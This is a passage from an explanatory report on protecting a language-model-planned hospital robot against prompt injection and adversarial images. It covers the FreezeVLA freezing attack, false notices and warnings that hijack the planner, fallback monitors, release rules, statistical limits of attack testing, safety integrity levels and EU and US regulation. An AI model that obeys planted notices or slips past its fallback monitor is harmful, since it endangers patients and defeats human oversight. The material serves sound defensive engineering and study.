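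Altered images can also stop a robot. *FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) made small changes to camera images that caused vision-language-action models to stop acting, whatever instruction the user gave. The attack succeeded 76.2% of the time on average across three models: 95.4% on OpenVLA, 73.3% on SpatialVLA and 59.8% on π0. Random noise of the same size froze OpenVLA 8.3% of the time and never froze the other two. The attacker had full access to each model, and the tests used images from simulated benchmarks, so the figures don't show how often a sticker in a real room would work.

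A frozen robot can look as if it has finished its task or is waiting for the next one. Many safety systems check for a "heartbeat", a regular signal that shows a component is still running, and switch to the fallback if the signal stops. A model that keeps sending valid commands to do nothing would pass that test, so the monitor should also check for progress. For example, it could raise an alarm if the robot has a delivery to make but hasn't moved for 30 seconds.

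### Responding to a warning without giving up the task

A robot must still stop immediately in a real emergency. A wired emergency button, or a laser scanner that detects someone in the robot's path, can stop it without the model. A spoken warning is harder to handle, because a false warning can use the same words as a true one.

Steinberg and Gal recommend dealing with this outside the prompt, for example by verifying the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model, or by using a separate classifier or hardware safeguards. They didn't test any of these.

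One response is to look for independent confirmation. If a robot hears a fire warning, its software can query the building's fire alarm system. The confirming source must be one the attacker doesn't control, so two warnings through the same microphone should count as one. But an unconfirmed warning may still be true, since somebody may have fallen around a corner where there is no sensor coverage.

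The robot can slow down while it checks. Ma and colleagues criticise current systems for often continuing when very uncertain, instead of slowing down, looking again or postponing the action. At 0.3 m/s, the hospital robot would need less than five centimetres to brake, so even with a two-second check it would stop within about 65 centimetres. A limited-speed mode therefore gives a large model, or a person watching the camera, time to check the scene.

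This also limits what an attacker can achieve. Suppose somebody plays a false warning every minute. If each warning stops the robot until a member of staff arrives three minutes later, the robot is stationary at least three quarters of the time. If each warning instead slows the robot from 1.5 to 0.3 m/s for ten seconds, its average speed falls only to 1.3 m/s. Even under continuous warnings, it would still move at a fifth of its normal speed. But some warnings justify a full stop, and the hospital would have to decide which.

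The right balance between false alarms and missed dangers depends on how much harm each does. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS with lift doors. Doors that reopen for no reason are a nuisance, but doors that fail to detect a person can injure someone, so their designers should accept more false alarms. For Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Its designers therefore put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions, and let it act only in the last second and a half before recovery becomes impossible.

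If the robot stops, it can wait briefly and try again, which helps if the cause has gone away, such as a trolley that was blocking the corridor. But a hostile notice or an altered image can stay in view indefinitely, because a stopped robot's camera doesn't move. The second attempt should therefore change something, for example by letting the fallback controller reverse the robot a few metres before the model receives a new image. After a set number of failed attempts, the robot should go to a safe place and call someone.

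A human operator can resolve cases that the robot can't, but operators who receive many false alarms tend to stop checking them. Operators also need time to act. If the medicine is due at 14:30 and a nurse needs 15 minutes to fetch and deliver the package, the robot has to ask for help by 14:15. It could be programmed to ask for help even when it is only running late, since a delay affects the patient the same way whatever the cause.

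### When may the model take over again?

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish two ways of returning control. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the machine is safe again. A latched system waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular position or a decision by a person who has investigated the problem.

Auto GCAS keeps control until the aircraft is on a course clear of the ground, then returns it to the pilot. This is reasonable for a pilot, who will either be awake again or trigger another rescue. But moving a robot away from a wall doesn't remove the hostile text from a hijacked model's memory, so a system that returns control as soon as the robot is clear might return it to a model that immediately repeats the same command.

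The release rule could depend on why the fallback took over. If someone simply stepped in front of the robot, it can resume when the way is clear. To avoid rapid switching, the fallback might take over when h reaches zero but not hand back until h has risen to half a metre. If the model proposed an action outside the signed mission, a stricter sequence seems sensible:

1. The software saves the camera image, the transcript and the rejected command, so that somebody can investigate.
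2. It starts the model afresh with the signed mission and current sensor readings, leaving out any text that the model read or wrote since setting off.
3. The model proposes a new plan, which has to pass every check again.
4. The robot runs at limited speed for the first part of the new plan.
5. If the model breaks the mission again, only a person can return control to it.

Starting afresh also makes the model lose useful information, such as which corridor was blocked. The software could keep facts that trusted sensors had confirmed. The model may also read the same notice on the next attempt, so the fifth step is necessary.

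The model should have no way to end the fallback or change the release rule. Hobbs and colleagues report that being able to turn Auto GCAS off helped pilots trust it. A robot's fallback may need an off switch too, but only authorised people should be able to use it.

### Few tests with a hijacked planner

Few published tests pit a fallback layer against a hijacked language-model planner. The closest is probably RoboGuard's test on a real wheeled robot, but RoboGuard checked each plan before the robot carried it out. No second controller had to take over from the model while the robot was driving towards something.

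Other studies cover part of the problem:

- The survey by Huang and colleagues mentions a system that combines safety validation with tracking of the robot's state and reports a 30.8% increase in task success under injection attacks. That figure doesn't show how often the robot entered a dangerous state or how well it recovered.
- Obi and colleagues tried SafeGate on a real robot and found its runtime monitoring useful, but the results were qualitative and the tests concerned unsafe commands, not a model that had been hijacked on the way.
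- Chepuri and Srivastava did use hijacked planners, but without a simulator or a robot, so no fallback controller had to bring a machine to a stop.

This gap matters less for braking than for recovery. A monitor that calculates stopping distances should respond to a bad command the same way whatever its source, so engineers can test it with a deliberately reckless controller instead of a language model. But they need a hijacked model to find out whether the robot stops too often, whether the attack survives a restart, and whether the robot ever finishes its job.

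Liu and colleagues recommend that studies of runtime defences report the gain in safety along with ordinary task success, delay, how often the defence intervenes and how often recovery succeeds. A test of the hospital robot would have to continue after the first stop, with the false notice still on the wall, until the medicine reached Station 101 or a nurse came to fetch it.

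## What evidence do safety standards and regulators ask for?

Anyone who buys, insures or licenses the hospital robot will want evidence that its protective layers work. Engineers usually provide this through functional safety, the part of a machine's safety that depends on its protective systems working correctly. Functional safety standards limit how often those systems may fail, but they mainly address worn-out parts and design errors rather than people who deliberately look for a case where the systems fail, such as someone who puts up a false notice.

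### Integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the international standard on which many industries base their own functional safety rules. It deals with safety functions, such as stopping the robot when its laser scanner detects a person ahead. Designers give each function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much risk it has to remove. If the function has to act no more than once a year, the target is the chance that it fails when needed. If it acts more often, the target is a rate of dangerous failures per hour:

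| Level | Chance of failure when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million |

These figures cover random hardware failures, such as a relay contact that welds shut. Engineers can estimate the rate from records of similar parts, because the timing of a relay's failure doesn't depend on how much harm it would do. Software bugs cause systematic failures, which have a definite cause and recur until somebody changes the design or the procedures around it. For systematic failures, IEC 61508 prescribes methods of specification, review and testing that become stricter at each level.

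A hijacked model fails more like buggy software than like a worn relay. Suppose a model wrongly obeys one in 10,000 of the notices a robot might meet. If notices appear at random, the robot makes about one mistake per 10,000 notices. But an attacker who finds a notice that the model wrongly obeys can print it, and the robot may then obey it almost every time. Redundancy also helps less against an attacker. If two relays each fail once in 1,000 demands and their failures are independent, they will fail together about once in a million demands, but two copies of a model will probably both obey the same notice.

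An attacker can also cause the protective layers to be needed more often, which can lower the SIL they meet. Suppose the robot's braking monitor develops a hidden dangerous fault once per million hours, and technicians test it once a year. The chance that it is out of order at any given moment averages 0.44%, which meets SIL 2. If the model drives at somebody once in ten years, the monitor will fail to prevent a collision about once in 2,300 years. If a hijacked model drives at people constantly, any fault leads to a collision almost at once, so a collision will happen about every 114 years and the same monitor meets only SIL 1.

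Designers should rate the monitor as if the model were always hostile. The monitor's failure rate remains valid under attack because malicious text, such as words on a notice, can't wear out its parts.

### How much does a clean test prove?

If a model resists all n attacks in a test, the formula for repeated independent attempts also shows how high the success rate p of a single attack could still be. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of n failures in a row, (1−p)^n, falls to 5%:

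(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If p were any higher, the test would have produced at least one successful attack more than 95% of the time.

No attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded with safeguards on in the 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser test, so the bound is 3/129, or 2.3%. This bound applies to the share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten attempts would succeed. Using all 1,290 attempts would give 0.23%, but the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. For the 35 attacks that RoboGuard blocked on a real robot, the bound is about 8%.

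This table shows roughly how many trials a manufacturer would need to show that a rate is below the upper limit for each integrity level:

| Rate to show | Level with that limit | Trials if no attack succeeds | Trials if one attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | SIL 1 | 30 | 47 |
| Below 1 in 100 | SIL 2 | 300 | 470 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | SIL 3 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | SIL 4 | 30,000 | 47,000 |

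Testing soon becomes impractical for the hourly targets. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours takes three million hours with no such failure, which is 342 years for one robot or nearly three and a half years for a fleet of 100. If the manufacturer installs a new model during that time, the count has to start again because the earlier hours were on a different system.

Even 3,000 trials without a failure provide no evidence about an attack that nobody tried. The formula is valid only if the trials are a random sample of the attacks the robot will face, but an attacker chooses which attack to use.

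A model test is more useful for other purposes. One successful attack disproves a claim that a model is immune. Tests can also show whether a new version is worse than the old one, and how often the layers around the model will have to intervene. But the Frontier Model Forum points out that many agent security problems have no standardised benchmark, so a regulator can't simply set a pass mark.

### Joining safety and security

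Security standards classify attackers and attacks rather than failure rates. IEC 62443, for industrial control systems, has four security levels, which range from protection against accidental or casual misuse to protection against attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. Under ISO/SAE 21434, for road vehicles, engineers rate how much damage an attack could do and how feasible it is. They can rate feasibility by the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. An attack using a printed notice would probably rate as highly feasible, since anyone with a printer and access to the corridor can put one up.

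The draft third edition of IEC 61508 links safety and security standards. According to *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, the British standards body BSI's page on the first part, engineers must consider malevolent and unauthorised actions when they analyse hazards. If they identify a reasonably foreseeable threat, they must take measures against it at every relevant stage of the system's life. For security measures, the draft refers them to other standards, including IEC 62443. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for the second part, *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), gives a publication date of 7 September 2026 but lists the document as unpublished.

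A safety case brings the evidence together. It is a structured argument that a machine is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place, with evidence for each claim. The hospital robot's safety case might make these claims:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| The robot will brake in time, whatever the model proposes | Braking calculations and tests, integrity levels of the scanner and brakes |
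| It won't hand over medicine at a destination nobody signed for | Review and proof of the authorisation gate, tests of the positioning system |
| An attacker can't get around these checks | Network separation, protection of the signing keys, attempted break-ins by hired testers |
| Medicine arrives on time despite false notices and warnings | Trials of the complete robot with hospital staff |

Tests of the model mainly support the last claim. The first two must hold for every output the model could produce, and engineers can't test every possible output. They can instead show that every command passes through the monitor and the gate, and that both handle any command correctly.

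The safety case should rely only on the gate's failure rate and give no credit for the model's resistance to attack. If fewer than 2.3% of attacks hijack the model and the gate fails once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the two rates gives less than one failure in 43,000 attacks. But once an attacker has a notice that works, it hijacks the model close to 100% of the time, which leaves only the gate's failure rate of one in 1,000.

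### What the rules require at the end of 2026

Among the main official texts on such machines, few name prompt injection. One that does is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with other US agencies and partners from six other countries. The position in December 2026 is:

| Text | Status | Names prompt injection? |
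|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | No |
| CISA and partners' guidance | Published December 2025, voluntary | Yes |
| US law on medical-device cybersecurity | In force since 2023 | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Applies since 2021 | No |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. This seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, but the attacks it lists include data poisoning and adversarial examples. An assessor who worked only from that list might therefore test the robot with patterned stickers and never show it a false notice. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe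 plans as ways to make a system robust.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as safety components in critical infrastructure. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028.

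If a type of system was on the market before the relevant date, manufacturers can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until they significantly change its design. Replacing the language model might count as such a change, so a company that updates its robot every few months may not keep this exemption for long.

The hospital robot is probably machinery, and the AI Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply directly to machinery, according to a memorandum published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The European Commission must instead write them into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028.

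The amended definition of a "safety component" may also matter. AI meant only for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function, but a component still counts if its failure endangers people or property. A manufacturer could argue that its planner only automates deliveries and that the gates make its failures harmless. A regulator could reply that a missed dose endangers the patient even if the robot drives safely.

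The Machinery Regulation itself applies from 20 January 2027, a date that IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, notes was corrected from 14 January. The European Union's consolidated text has three provisions that matter here:

- Manufacturers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record interventions in its software. A notice on a wall changes no software, so this provision may not cover it.
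- Control systems must, where appropriate, withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties leading to a hazardous situation". After so many published demonstrations, a manufacturer could hardly call a misleading sign unforeseeable. It is less clear that a package at the wrong station is a hazardous situation.
- Autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". That is close to the idea of a signed mission, but a language model that stops learning before installation may not count as self-evolving.

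The regulation also requires some machines of this third kind to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But the requirement covers only software that performs safety functions, so a robot might comply without saving the photograph of the notice that misled its planner.

The guidance from CISA and its partners concerns operational technology, meaning the computers that control physical processes such as water treatment or power generation. It lists prompt injection as a cybersecurity risk specific to AI, but it sets no test for it. It also advises operators to:

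- limit active control by AI without a person in the loop;
- make sure that processes can revert to conventional automation or manual control;
- send data out of the control network to the AI, without giving the AI lasting access back in.

The last measure would do the most to contain an injection, because a hijacked model that only receives data could give an operator bad advice but couldn't open a valve itself. However, all of this guidance is voluntary.

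Medical-device rules are older and more general. US law requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to have a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and to list the device's software components. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that discusses threats such as data poisoning and model evasion. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires protection, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop a device from working as intended. It is debatable whether hidden text in a scan from another clinic counts as access to the device that reads the scan. A robot that only carries medicine is probably not a medical device.

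Standards for AI in safety functions are still in preparation. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that sets no requirements. The headings in its section on malicious inputs mention adversarial machine learning but not prompt injection.

DIN, the German standards body, says on its project page *Artificial intelligence* that ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to add requirements, covers both AI inside a safety function and conventional safety functions that supervise AI. According to a BSI page, it will also include general considerations on how security threats affect safety. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

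### Should a language model be part of a safety function?

One view is that language models should have no part in safety functions. CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control. They reason that models are unreliable and invent facts, so their advice applies even without an attack. The Bureau of Indian Standards document notes that some safety standards forbid AI altogether.

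The same document sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows which methods would be enough for Class III. Deep learning models are likely to be in Class II or III. The draft of IEC 61508 covers Class I software and, together with TS 22440, Class II software. If a language model belongs in Class III, a manufacturer therefore couldn't use either document to justify putting it in a safety function.

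The opposing view is that models can be used if conventional safety functions keep the machine within fixed, verified limits whatever the model does. The technical report allows for this too. Existing standards are enough for AI of any class if it is separated well enough that it can't affect the safety function.

But separate software may not be enough to meet that condition. The report classifies AI that changes how often a safety function has to act as a separate category, indirect influence, and a hijacked planner that keeps driving at people has this effect. According to the report, there are no known methods sufficient for Class III technology in that category. Rating the monitor for constant attack, as in the braking example, would answer much of this objection, because the model could not then trigger the monitor more often than the monitor's designers had assumed.

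For collisions, the two views lead to much the same design, in which a language model proposes movements and a simple monitor decides whether to brake. They differ more over dangers that a laser scanner can't recognise, such as disinfectant left beside a patient's drinking water. Excluding the model from the safety function leaves these dangers to written rules and to people, who can also miss them. Including it could catch more of them, but if the robot's safety depends on the model's output, an attacker only has to make the model misidentify the disinfectant as water.

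A reasonable compromise is to let the model stop the robot but never overrule another check. The technical report allows for AI that only adds protection and whose failure doesn't raise the risk above an acceptable level. The safety case would then not rely on the model to catch dangers, and a hijacked model could delay the robot but couldn't release its brakes. The hospital would still have to limit how often false warnings stop deliveries and make sure that staff keep looking for misplaced disinfectant instead of expecting the robot to notice it.
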